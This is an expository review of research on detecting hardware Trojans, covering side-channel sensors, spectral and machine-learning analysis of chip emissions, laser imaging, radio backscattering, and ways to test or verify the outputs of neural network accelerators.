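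Lecomte and colleagues tested their method on 19 FPGA boards, using registers of different sizes as imitation Trojans. They drew batches of boards 500 times for each batch size and calculated a success rate, defined as the share of infected batches flagged minus the share of clean batches flagged. With the on-chip oscillators, the rate reached 100% for a 64-bit register, which occupied 0.32% of the FPGA. For 8-bit and 16-bit registers, it was above 80% but below 100%.

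An external electromagnetic probe reached 98% for the 64-bit register, which switched during one clock cycle of each encryption. The probe did not work well for smaller registers. It needs no on-chip sensors, so it suits finished chips better, though the tester still needs a trusted batch.

These rates may be too high for real production. With only 19 boards, batches of ten or more had to share some boards, which the researchers acknowledge reduces the effect of process variation. They could also program the same board with and without the imitation Trojan, whereas a foundry's clean and infected chips are different pieces of silicon. The method also assumes the attacker infects the whole batch. If only 5 of 100 chips carried the Trojan, the average shift would be a twentieth as large.

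UNM describes a related 2016 method by Ismari, Lamech and colleagues that needs a trusted design but no trusted chips. They average each path's delay over many chips and compare the average with a single simulation. Their on-chip timer can resolve differences of about 25 picoseconds.

### Evidence from sensors on manufactured chips

Ring oscillators have also been used in several experiments outside FPGAs, with mixed results. Zhang and Tehranipoor used a network of them to distinguish infected from clean FPGAs in 2011, and a later study tried the idea on a manufactured 90 nm chip. Lecomte and colleagues report that the later study only partly confirmed the FPGA results, possibly because the chip's built-in counter measured the oscillators less accurately than a laboratory instrument. The Waterloo thesis had more success with 28 nm devices. Its statistical test correctly classified all of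 them as clean or infected, but it used only one benchmark Trojan.

Designers can also build electromagnetic sensors into the chip. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) describes an array on a manufactured 65 nm chip whose sensors can change shape, size and location. The array monitors the chip while it runs, without needing a trusted chip for comparison.

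All of these sensors have to be part of the design. An FPGA owner can add oscillators later by reprogramming the chip, but the buyer of an ordinary processor cannot.

### Looking for Trojans without a trusted reference

If a designer trusts the design but not the foundry, a simulation can replace the trusted chip. In 2017, He, Zhao and colleagues compared a chip's electromagnetic spectrum with one calculated from its source code. Someone who buys a finished chip has no source code to simulate, so researchers have looked for patterns in a chip's own emissions that would reveal a Trojan without any reference.

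Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, assume that a chip's emissions normally change as it moves through different stages of work. An always-on Trojan adds a constant signal, which should make the emissions more uniform. They cut each recording into short windows and calculate which frequencies are present in each. They then use a statistical model to group the results into overlapping clusters, choosing the number of clusters that fits best, and repeat the process with different window lengths.

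The experiment used 500 recordings of a circuit for AES, a common encryption standard, with and without a Trojan that leaks the key. For the clean circuit, the number of clusters fell as the windows got longer. For the infected circuit, it was lower and stayed near three across the middle range of window lengths.

The study gives no detection rate and has only one circuit of each kind. The method also has no fixed threshold. Tahghigh and Salmani had the clean circuit's results for comparison, so they could see that the infected circuit's were steadier. A buyer with one unknown chip would have a single curve and no clear way to judge it.

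The follow-up, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026), used an AES circuit on an Artix-7 FPGA and two always-on Trojans: a key-leaking Trojan based on the same Trust-Hub benchmark as before, and a 101-gate ring oscillator. This time the number of clusters for the key-leaking Trojan stayed near the maximum of ten instead of near three. Tahghigh and Salmani now warn against relying on the number of clusters alone, but they do not explain the reversal.

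The researchers instead measured how often the number of clusters reached the maximum and how much it varied between runs. The clean circuit rarely reached the maximum and varied more. The key-leaking Trojan reached it consistently at every window length, while the ring oscillator did so mainly with short windows. These patterns held when the researchers changed the maximum to 8 or 12. The results are hard to generalise from because a different clean circuit could have its own steady signals. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe's position and environmental noise could affect the outcome.

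### Triggered Trojans in unlabelled recordings

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) addresses a different case, in which the trigger fires during some of the measurements. The software turns each electromagnetic recording into a picture of its frequencies over time and passes it to VGG-16, a neural network for recognising images. It reduces the network's output to one number per recording, then checks whether the numbers form one cluster or two. If there are two, the smaller might consist of the recordings in which the trigger fired.

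The researchers put four Trojans, one at a time, into an AES circuit on an FPGA. Two leak the key and two switch off encryption. Each experiment used 1,000 inputs. The method used no labelled examples, and it flagged all four infected circuits and cleared the clean one. The researchers tested it on only one kind of FPGA board and did not measure how results differ between boards.

The Trojans also fired far more often than the researchers expect in practice. The estimated share of abnormal recordings was between 21% and 50% in the experiments, but they estimate that a triggered Trojan may appear in only 2% to 5% of recordings. Their rule clears any chip where the estimated share is below 20%, so it would miss a Trojan that fired as rarely as they expect.

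The result closest to the threshold raises another doubt. According to the researchers' list, one of the Trojans that disable encryption was active during 106 of 1,000 encryptions. The method put 21% of the recordings in the abnormal cluster, about twice that share. Unless the Trojan's effect lasted beyond those encryptions, about half of the flagged recordings were normal. If the method had flagged only the recordings made while the Trojan was active, the share would have been about 11% and the rule would have classified the chip as Trojan-free.

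This Trojan passes the input to the output without encrypting it. A tester who compared the output with the correct encrypted text would notice as soon as the Trojan fired, without measuring emissions. The method may be more useful for the key-leaking Trojans, which can leave the output correct.

### Classifiers trained on power recordings

Other researchers train classifiers on recordings of circuits with and without Trojans. Many use a public dataset of power and electromagnetic measurements from FPGAs running Trust-Hub Trojans. *A Siamese deep learning framework for efficient hardware Trojan detection* (Nasr, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) reports 86.78% accuracy on this dataset. According to *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026), that figure covers only Trojans that had already been triggered. Two studies from 2026 try to recognise dormant Trojans as well.

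#### Neural differential equations

*Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a clean circuit's next power reading from the previous 50. The network treats the readings as samples of a continuous signal. If its prediction errors on a new recording are unusually large, the software reports a Trojan. The network learns only from clean recordings, but the researchers set the error threshold using labelled recordings from both clean and infected circuits.

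The dataset includes real recordings of dormant Trojans, but the study's scores for dormant Trojans come from clean recordings with random noise added. Accuracy was 55.7% with noise at 1% of peak power, 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. These scores show how well the method detects random noise, but a real dormant Trojan could produce a regular pattern instead, as the researchers acknowledge. A noisier measuring instrument might also trigger the same alarm as a Trojan.

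#### Frequency-domain transformers

Senevirathne and Rezaei used power recordings of real dormant Trojans. Their software converts each recording into its component frequencies. A counter that switches with the clock adds power at particular frequencies, which is easier to see in this form than in the original recording. The software then divides the frequencies into 79 groups, and a transformer neural network analyzes the relationships between them.

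The study covers eight Trojans that leak an encryption key. Accuracy averaged 89.56% for dormant Trojans and 92.31% for active ones, but it depended on how the Trojan leaked the key.

| How the Trojan leaks the key | Trojans | Average accuracy, dormant | Average accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in switching power | 3 | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Radio signals | 3 | 86.2% | 88.6% |
| Changes in leakage current | 2 | 82.9% | 87.9% |

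Senevirathne and Rezaei explain that the three Trojans in the top row contain counters and code generators that run on the encryption circuit's clock even before the trigger fires, while the payloads are dormant. The Trojans that rely on leakage current are closer to the nearly static case, and one of them had the lowest score, 77.3%.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each Trojan on labelled recordings of that Trojan. They shuffled the recordings and used 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. The scores therefore show that a classifier can recognise a Trojan it was trained on, in recordings from the same dataset. A defender looking for an unknown Trojan has no labelled recordings of it, and the study did not test a classifier on a Trojan missing from its training data.

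The study uses "TrojanDisabled" for the clean class in its classifier, but its description of the dataset uses "Trojan-disabled" for dormant Trojans. This makes it harder to be sure which recordings the study compared to get the dormant scores.

#### Thousands of recordings from one or two boards

Senevirathne and Rezaei report that the dataset comes from a single FPGA for each benchmark, but Senevirathne and colleagues report that its makers used two boards. Either way, the thousands of test recordings provide strong evidence about one or two devices but almost none about how other devices vary.

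Senevirathne and Rezaei imitated process variation by scaling the test recordings and adding filtered noise. Accuracy for dormant Trojans fell from 89.56% to 88.71% with 5% variation and to 80.42% with 20%. But the software removes overall scaling before it classifies a recording, so nearly all of the drop came from the noise. Real chips also differ in how individual regions behave, which this test does not reproduce.

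A classifier can also learn differences unrelated to the Trojan. Lecomte and colleagues found that placing the same encryption circuit differently on an FPGA changes the pattern of supply voltage across the chip. If design software placed the clean and infected versions of a circuit differently, their power recordings could differ even when the Trojan was inactive. Testing on several boards would not remove this problem, so researchers would also need clean circuits with different placements.

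The table compares the 2026 studies. None of them used a chip with a Trojan that a foundry had manufactured into the silicon.

| Study | Device | Trojans | Labelled examples of the Trojan? | Chip-to-chip variation tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahghigh and Salmani, first always-on study | AES circuit, device not named | 1 always-on | No | No | Visible difference, no detection rate |
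| Tahghigh and Salmani, second always-on study | FPGA | 2 always-on | No | No | Visible difference, no detection rate |
| Tahghigh and Salmani, triggered Trojans | FPGA | 4, all fired during the test | No | No | Flagged all 4 and cleared 1 clean circuit |
| Senevirathne and colleagues | FPGA | Random noise in place of dormant Trojans | Yes, to set the alarm level | No separate test on an unseen board | 55.7% to 92.2%, depending on the noise |
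| Senevirathne and Rezaei | FPGA | 8, dormant and active | Yes, in training | Only with artificial variation | 89.56% dormant, 92.31% active |

Leakage current is the main thing to measure in a nearly static Trojan, but the electromagnetic emission methods used in the 2026 studies cannot detect a steady current. Other researchers therefore send light or radio waves into the chip and measure what comes back.

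## Probing a chip without waiting for the trigger

Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light at wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres. An infrared laser aimed at the back of a chip reaches the transistors without crossing the metal wiring on the front, and some of the light reflects back out. Engineers looking for manufacturing defects developed most of the techniques that use this light. In *Trojan Awakener*, the main attempt to use one of these techniques to find dormant Trojans, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) paused a chip and mapped which of its transistors were on. Another group reflected radio waves off a running chip.

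### Earlier optical methods and their gaps

The simplest approach is to photograph the chip. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used a lightly modified digital camera to photograph chips through their backs while they were still mounted in finished products. The camera shows features micrometres in size, while the smallest features on current chips measure nanometres. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Backside Optical Imaging*, by Zhou and colleagues, reports that a picture from the back easily reveals replaced or rearranged filler and logic cells, even in an idle chip. Dorschel and colleagues nevertheless consider infrared imaging limited by its resolution.

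Photon emission analysis detects the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch and the little they give off when they leak current. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) explains that mapping idle transistors requires a high leakage current, which restricts the method to certain chips. The analyst also has to know where a clean chip would glow. According to Krachenfels and colleagues, one team compared its emission maps with those of a trusted chip in 2011 and with a trusted layout in 2014.

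Electro-optical frequency mapping scans a laser across the back of a running chip and measures the reflected light. The voltage on a transistor changes the number of mobile charges in the silicon, which changes how much light it reflects. A filter keeps only the part of the reflected signal that varies at a chosen frequency. The clock signal reaches every flip-flop, so a filter set to the clock frequency makes the flip-flops appear as bright spots.

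In *SPARTA* (2020), Stern, Mehta and colleagues applied this to Trojans by locating all the flip-flops that a design used on an FPGA and matching them to the intended design. A related patent application, *Systems and Methods for Laser Probing for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2021), describes comparing the map with a trusted layout or with a second map.

This method should expose a trigger that counts events, because a counter needs flip-flops. It would miss the trigger in the adder example, because those gates have no clock input and do not switch at a regular frequency.

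### Reading transistors while the clock is stopped

Laser logic state imaging removes the need for switching. Intel engineers published it in 2014 as a tool for finding defects, and it works in four steps:

1. The operator stops the clock, so every flip-flop holds its value and the gates stop switching.
2. A modified power supply makes the supply voltage ripple at a fixed frequency. Krachenfels and colleagues varied a 1-volt supply by 150 to 200 millivolts about 80,000 times a second.
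3. A laser scans the back of the chip point by point. The ripple changes the amount of mobile charge in each transistor, and the reflected light varies with it. Transistors that are on respond differently from those that are off.
4. A filter keeps only the variation at the ripple's frequency, and software records its strength at each point as brightness.

Every gate connected to the power supply holds a 0 or a 1, even if it has never affected the chip's output. The extra gates in the adder chip would therefore contribute to the image even if the chip had never received the pair of numbers chosen as the trigger.

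### Detecting a changed bit in an FPGA

Krachenfels and colleagues tested the technique on FPGAs. An FPGA builds its logic from lookup tables, small memories that store the output for every combination of inputs. Its owner loads a configuration that sets the tables' contents and the wiring between them. An attacker who rewrites the configuration after delivery can add a Trojan without changing the shape of anything on the chip, so dismantling the chip and imaging its cells would not reveal it.

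The method assumes that the design house takes images of the clean FPGA before shipping it. A tester later images the chip again in the same way and subtracts one set from the other, and any difference suggests tampering. Both sets must show the chip stopped in the same clock cycle, because ordinary data changes between cycles and would also appear as a difference.

The original study used two 28 nm FPGAs, a Xilinx Kintex-7 and a Microchip PolarFire, and an extended version by Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2023) added a 20 nm Xilinx UltraScale. On the two Xilinx chips, the researchers could detect changes as small as a single bit in one lookup table. The smallest change they describe on the PolarFire was two bits. They could also detect a change in one input to a lookup table and a signal that took a different route across the chip.

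Altering more bits did not consistently make the difference in the images larger. The researchers suspect that most of the signal comes from the transistors that select among the stored bits, not from the memory cells. The visibility of a change would then depend on the data in the chip when the clock stops. On the PolarFire, an altered lookup table stood out more when all its inputs were 0 than when they were all 1.

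The researchers loaded two Trojans from Trust-Hub onto the Kintex-7. One added six gates to the circuit c2670, and the other added gates and a 15-state counter to s1423. Both showed up clearly in the areas examined, while two images of the clean s1423 design from separate runs showed no clear differences. The researchers had fixed the position of all the original logic, which made the test harder because recompiling a design with a Trojan usually moves many other parts too.

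Krachenfels and colleagues conclude that no malicious change to an FPGA's configuration would stay undetected, but they tested only two Trojans and a few dozen small edits, which is thin evidence for so broad a claim. They judged the images by eye, reported no rate of missed changes or false positives, and noticed that slight drift in the microscope's focus also produced small differences. They did not report comparing two specimens of the same chip. Their results therefore apply best to a design house that images each device before shipping it. If it instead kept one set of reference images for a whole batch, process variation could look like tampering.

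### Time and equipment

The team used a Hamamatsu PHEMOS-1000, a commercial microscope for finding defects in chips. The laser spent 2.1 to 5 milliseconds on each pixel in the published images, so an image of a million pixels would take 35 to 83 minutes. Covering all the logic in a chip takes many such images. Parvin, Goli and colleagues, who study the same technique, estimate that this takes hours to days, depending on the area.

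The chips needed little preparation. Two came with the silicon already exposed, and the researchers pried the lid off the PolarFire with a knife after cooling it in a household freezer. They did not thin or polish the silicon. The circuit boards needed more work. Their capacitors smooth the supply voltage and would also have smoothed out the deliberate ripple, so the researchers removed all but the smallest. They also replaced the voltage regulator on the two Xilinx boards. A working product needs those capacitors, so the researchers suggest adding switches that can disconnect them for an inspection.

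### Manufactured custom chips

Krachenfels and colleagues did not test a custom chip containing a Trojan added by the foundry, which would be part of the silicon. They argue that a tester could locate every transistor from the reflected light and compare the image with the trusted layout, without needing a trusted chip. A change that affects only the metal wiring could escape this check.

They also expect the technique to reveal two kinds of Trojan that are especially hard to find. One has a trigger that slowly charges a small capacitor, and the ripple would alter the capacitor's charge and the light it reflects. The other is a change in dopants, which destructive imaging of shapes misses but which also affects reflection. They base both expectations on earlier measurements of ordinary capacitors and transistors.

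Parvin, Goli and colleagues, in *LAT-UP* (2023), simulated the images that such Trojans would produce. They modeled a gate with altered doping, an inverter with one transistor 32 nm long instead of 28 nm, and a capacitor trigger in the arithmetic unit of a small processor. Subtracting the image of the clean circuit revealed each change, but the longer transistor made only a faint difference, which they expect to be harder to detect on a real chip. They had to assume how strongly a transistor with altered doping reflects light, and their simulated images did not include process variation.

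Comparing a real chip with a simulated one requires knowing how much light each type of transistor reflects. The foundry could supply these figures, but it is the party under suspicion. Parvin and colleagues suggest placing single transistors of various sizes in spaces that would otherwise hold filler cells, so the designer can measure them on the finished chip and use the results in the simulation. Measuring them in several places would also account for variation across the chip. Only someone who controls the design before manufacture can do this.

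*OPTI-Sim* (2024), from the Bremen group, simulates optical probing directly from layout files to help designers protect chips against attackers who use lasers to read secret data. The published evidence that laser logic state imaging can detect a Trojan inserted by a foundry still consists of simulation and argument.

### Reflecting radio waves off the chip

Backscattering works on the same principle as the tags in contactless cards and shop labels, which communicate by changing how they reflect a reader's radio signal. A logic gate has a slightly different impedance when its output is 0 than when it is 1, so the chip's reflection of a steady radio wave changes as its gates switch.

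Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues used this effect on FPGAs in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019). Ordinary electromagnetic measurements pick up the brief burst of current when a gate switches, whereas the change in impedance lasts for the rest of the clock cycle. The tester can also strengthen the outgoing wave or move it to a frequency with less interference.

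The researchers held one probe near the chip to transmit at 3.031 GHz and another to receive the reflection. Switching in the chip adds components to the reflected signal at intervals equal to the clock frequency. They measured the first 35 of these on one side of the transmitted frequency and divided each by the one before it, which cancels the effect of small differences in the probes' distance from the chip. They used measurements from a clean board to find the average and normal spread of each ratio. The software flagged a chip if the total deviation of its ratios from the averages exceeded the sum of those spreads.

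The researchers trained the method on one board with a clean AES encryption circuit and tested it on nine others. On each of the nine, they took 20 measurements of the clean circuit and 20 of each of three versions with a dormant Trojan. All 720 decisions were correct. They made the clean circuit by deleting the Trojan's logic from the infected one, which left the rest of the logic in the same place. This rules out the differences in placement that can mislead classifiers trained on power recordings.

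They compared backscattering with ordinary electromagnetic emission on the same task. The table shows the share of infected measurements each method detected without false positives.

| Measurement | Dormant Trojan | Triggered Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Backscattering | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary emission | 15% | 70% |

With the alarm level low enough to catch every dormant Trojan, ordinary emission also flagged half of the clean measurements.

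Only the payloads of these Trojans were inactive. Each trigger watched the AES circuit's 128-bit input, and the researchers flipped all 128 bits in every clock cycle, so the perfect score may not carry over to a nearly static trigger. The wires that connect a trigger to the original circuit also change its impedance, which could help detection, but the experiment did not separate this effect from that of the switching input.

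Trigger size affected detection more than payload size did. The full trigger took up 0.27% of the AES circuit, and a version half that size was still detected every time. Accuracy fell significantly for a version that monitored only 32 bits and took up 0.08% of the circuit. Moving the trigger away from the signals it monitored made it easier to detect, because the connecting wires were longer.

### Sorting a hundred boards without a trusted chip

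The 2019 experiment needed a board known to be clean. Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues removed this requirement in *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (2020). They measured a population of chips and used software to group those with similar reflections. An analyst then dismantles one chip from each group, and the result applies to the rest of the group.

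Researchers randomly loaded 100 FPGA boards with either a clean or an infected design. The software sorted every board correctly for nine dormant Trojans in three circuits, including some with triggers as small as 0.19% of the original circuit. Testing 100 boards gives much better evidence about process variation than testing nine, because a method that wrongly flagged one clean board in four would still clear nine clean boards about 7.5% of the time.

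Krachenfels and colleagues object that backscattering detects only larger changes, finds dormant Trojans reliably only with many false positives, and cannot sort a batch in which every chip is infected. The first objection agrees with the 2019 results for small triggers. The second does not hold for the larger triggers, which backscattering found without any false positives. The third matters less if the analyst dismantles a chip as planned, because a fully infected batch would form a single group and any chip taken from it would contain the Trojan.

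The bigger uncertainty is how the method would perform on large custom chips. Both experiments used small circuits on FPGAs. A trigger that takes up 0.27% of an AES circuit would take up 0.0027% of a chip 100 times larger. Nguyen and colleagues planned to test custom chips and design probes that focus on smaller areas.

### Seeing smaller transistors

The laser spot in the FPGA experiments was about 1 micrometre wide, so it covered many transistors at once. But the laser moved in steps of a few nanometres, and each position gave a slightly different mixture of signals from the same transistors. The measurements were detailed enough to reveal a change, but Krachenfels and colleagues thought them too coarse for reading the exact configuration by hand.

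A solid immersion lens, which touches the silicon, can improve the resolution to 200–250 nm. According to Krachenfels and colleagues, that is enough to distinguish individual transistors in a 14 nm chip, and Intel has used laser logic state imaging on single inverters of that generation. The transistors are larger than the name "14 nm" suggests, and the space between them also makes them easier to distinguish.

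Gate-all-around transistors are harder to probe optically because their metal gates completely block the light from the channels, according to a roadmap published in Electronic Device Failure Analysis in November 2023. Laser methods might still work, because the light could reach other parts of the transistor. The outlook for photon emission is worse because lower supply voltages and leakage currents shift the emitted light to longer wavelengths, which blur the image.

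### Reaching the back of the chip

Laser methods need a clear view of the silicon's back. Many processors come in flip-chip packages, in which the chip sits face down with its back pointing up. *BackMon*, a 2024 study of sensors that detect tampering from the back, notes that an attacker can reach the silicon in these packages just by removing the heat sink; an inspector can do the same.

Optical probing can reveal secrets as well as Trojans. Researchers have used laser logic state imaging to read the contents of flip-flops in a 60 nm FPGA and a secret key from a microcontroller's memory. Designers therefore have a reason to block optical probing, and a buyer who wants to inspect a protected chip may need the designer's help to get past its defences.

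### Power wiring on the back

Optical probing may be impossible on the newest chips. Manufacturers have traditionally put both power and signal wiring on the front of the chip. Intel, TSMC and Samsung have planned generations with the power wiring on the back, which leaves more room for signals and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. This also puts metal between the laser and the transistors. According to the 2023 roadmap, that should impede most optical techniques, including photon emission and laser probing.

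*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, an October 2026 conference presentation, states that laser voltage probing and photon emission "will no longer work" on these chips. The alternative is to read voltages with an electron beam, which needs a direct line of sight to each wire. Engineers have to cut holes with an ion beam to create one, but high-performance chips will have more than ten layers of metal on the front, with most of the local wiring at the bottom.

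Manufacturers are already adapting their defect searches to chips with back-side power. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a new process at Intel that combines newer probes, more elaborate preparation and better electrical diagnosis. TSMC engineers presented work on electron-beam probing of a chip with back-side power in November 2025. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* reports locating a fault in a 2 nm chip with back-side power from the heat of its transistors.

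These methods start from a known malfunction and use test patterns that reproduce it. A dormant Trojan causes no malfunction, so a tester would have to examine the whole chip. Cutting holes to reach every wire would damage the chip, so on these chips electron-beam probing lacks laser imaging's main advantage over dismantling.

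## Neural accelerators: what prototypes and tests show

Most experiments described so far used encryption circuits, small processors or public test circuits. A neural accelerator is harder to test, mainly because its owner chooses its computations after it leaves the factory.

### What an accelerator changes for the defender

An encryption chip has a fixed job, so a tester can work out the correct output for any input before the chip ships. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies design and manufacture accelerators without knowing which models will run on them, and often before those models exist. A factory can check that the chip multiplies and adds correctly on sample data, but it cannot test the chip with weights that nobody has trained. The paper also considers a Trojan that stays inactive until someone sets it up for a particular model after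 delivery, which no factory test could trigger.

The owner of a model usually checks it before using it, with methods such as comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file with the developer's or scanning the model for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Both methods examine the file, while the Trojan is in the chip. If the file contains the weight 0.5 and the chip multiplies by some other number, the fingerprint still matches. The prototype that Warnecke and colleagues built left the model untouched, so finding nothing wrong with a model is no evidence that the chip is free of Trojans. The prototype is a counterexample to the claim in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that hardware Trojans against neural networks need a matching Trojan in the model, which a scanner could find.

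Inputs are also very large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, takes up 150,528 bytes, so there are 2<sup>1,204,224</sup> possible images. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) argue in *HAMLOCK*, a study of image classifiers on altered accelerators, that this makes logic testing impractical. Test generators such as TARMAC fire many triggers without trying every input, but they target rare nets. An accelerator consists largely of adders and multipliers, where a trigger need not use rare nets, as in the adder example.

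Neural networks also tolerate small errors, so a test of overall accuracy can miss a Trojan. Engineers routinely convert a model's weights to less precise numbers to make it run faster. In the traffic-sign model that Warnecke and colleagues used, this conversion alone lowered accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94% on the altered accelerator, so a tester would have had no reason to suspect anything.

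Even accelerators without Trojans can give slightly different results for the same computation, because they round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. According to *TAO* (2025), a study of how to verify neural network computations, the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, and even in repeated runs on one GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of accelerator). A tester who compares two chips therefore has to decide how large a difference to ignore.

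The regular structure of an accelerator may help the defender. *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators* (Sun, Halak and Kazmierski, 2025) uses the similarity of the chip's processing elements to reduce the overhead of checks that a designer builds in before manufacture. In principle, the same similarity could also help someone who images or measures a finished chip, but this has not yet been shown on an accelerator.

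### How accelerators are tested for defects

Existing functional tests for accelerators are designed to find manufacturing defects. The best public data on how well they work come from Google. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of factory test. Scan tests use the chip's scan chains, and system-level tests run real workloads. Factories can rarely test a chip for more than a few minutes.

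About 5,000 defective chips per million pass these tests and fail later, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. The figure is similar for ordinary processors, GPUs and machine-learning accelerators. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result without warning. Across 11 computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not clearly better.

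Data centres therefore keep testing after delivery. The table below shows how Google found its defective machines on one server platform. Each row counts only machines that the methods in earlier rows had missed.

| How Google found the defective machine | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| Tests over a few days before the machine took on work | 12% |
| Tests during idle time or repairs | 29% |
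| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important software | 10% |

Deliberate testing found only 41% of these machines, and the rest were identified during ordinary work. Ordinary work often exposes a defect because the defect keeps causing errors, but a dormant Trojan causes none.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes similar tests on machines for training language models. After installation, the operator stresses the machine's computing units and the connections between them, then runs a small training job and compares the results with stored correct values. The operator can run these tests only when no customer is using the machine, so a chip that starts to fail during a months-long training run can go unnoticed.

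A fixed training job is a good test for defects, and it is worth repeating because defects can appear as a chip ages. It is much less useful against a Trojan, since repeating a job that does not contain the trigger will not help unless the Trojan activates after a countdown.

### Testing the arithmetic array

Some tests target the grid of multiply-accumulate units directly. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes a test for arrays that skip multiplications by zero. The test runs whenever the chip loads new weights, and it needs only four sets of inputs because it uses the weights already loaded.

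In the first test, every input is 1, so each column of the array adds up its own weights. If a column holds the weights 3, −1 and 4, the total should be 6. The chip then adds a stored −6, and any result other than 0 reveals a fault. In the second test, every input is −1 and the total starts at −1, so the column's output should be −7. Adding a stored 6 should give −1, which is all 1s in binary. Every bit differs between the binary forms of 6 and −7, so the two tests set each bit of the column's output to both 0 and 1. The third test checks that each unit selects the right input, and the fourth checks the registers that pass inputs from one column to the next.

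Peltekis and colleagues simulated the individual gates of an 8-by-8 array of units and injected one fault at a time by fixing a point in the circuit at 0 or 1. The tests detected 94.2% of the faults while the array ran the image classifier ResNet50, and 94.3% and 94.1% with two other networks. Coverage was 88.7% after the first layer of ResNet50 and rose as new weights exercised more of the circuit. The researchers did not manufacture the array, and it was small, with 64 units compared with 65,536 in Google's first Tensor Processing Unit.

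Peltekis and colleagues also mention a complementary approach, algorithm-based fault tolerance, which checks the chip's computations on the data it is actually processing. It finds an error only after the calculation has finished.

### Why defect coverage says little about Trojans

As with the factory tests in the first section, a coverage figure of 94% applies only to faults in the designer's netlist, so it would still be 94% if a foundry added 100 gates to the array.

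Coverage also does not predict very well how many real defects a test will find. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one common class of defects, over 90% of detections cannot be explained by the fault models behind the tests. The tests targeted other faults but caught the defective chips anyway, because a typical defect disturbs the circuit under many different inputs. A Trojan that acts only under one rare condition is unlikely to be caught by chance in this way.

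Even a failed test may not expose a Trojan. About 1,000 chips per million produce silent errors, and no Trojan has been confirmed in a commercial product, so a wrong result almost certainly comes from a defect. Operators therefore have little reason to investigate further, and they usually replace the chip because a diagnosis can take months. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to the vendor for detailed analysis, and the vendor could not reproduce the fault in 36% of those cases. An accelerator with a Trojan that occasionally corrupted results could easily be replaced as defective without anyone finding the Trojan.

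The pattern of errors would not necessarily distinguish a Trojan from accidental faults, which can also produce orderly errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of random faults in a GPU that took more than three million hours of computing. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the resulting errors, and the errors recurred at regular intervals that matched the groups of threads a GPU runs together.

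A better clue would be many chips giving the same wrong answer to the same input. Random defects differ from chip to chip, while a Trojan in the masks would be in every chip made from them. A design bug would also produce identical errors, so engineers would still have to find the cause.

### Checking the results of real work

A defender can also check the results of the accelerator's real work without having to guess the trigger in advance. The error shows up if the Trojan corrupts a result that the defender checks. Warnecke and colleagues say the way to detect malicious behaviour is to compare many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software, though this would reveal neither the trigger nor the Trojan's location. In 2023 they wrote that suitable methods for this were lacking.

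Running everything twice would defeat the purpose of an accelerator, but there are cheaper ways to check it. *Slalom* (2018) describes a method for a trusted processor that hands its matrix multiplications to a faster, untrusted one. Suppose the untrusted chip has to multiply an input x by a table of weights W and return the output y. The trusted processor chooses a secret list of random numbers, s, and calculates z = Ws once in advance. For each output, it then checks whether

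y · s = x · z

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If x is (3, 2) and the rows of W are (1, 2) and (4, 0), the correct output is (11, 6). With s = (5, 7), z is (19, 20), and both sides of the equation equal 97. If the chip returns (11, 7) instead, the left side becomes 104 and the check fails.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the chip performs a million multiplications and the check needs about 2,000. If each entry of s can take a million values, a wrong output passes with probability at most one in a million. The check requires exact arithmetic and covers only the matrix operations, so the trusted processor has to handle the other steps itself.

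TAO allows for the inexactness of ordinary arithmetic by giving each operation an error margin calculated for the particular model. It would catch a Trojan that changes a result by more than the margin but miss smaller changes. Narrowing the margin makes Trojan-free chips fail the check more often.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the need to allow a margin for rounding differences. The researchers wrote software for ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding decision of several Nvidia accelerators (the L40, L40S, A100 and H100). It predicted the exact outputs of language models on these chips, as long as certain conditions of the run were fixed. A defender can therefore check for an exact match without a trusted accelerator. The study aimed to check an untrusted owner's claims about what its chips had computed, and it did not test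 a chip that contained a Trojan.

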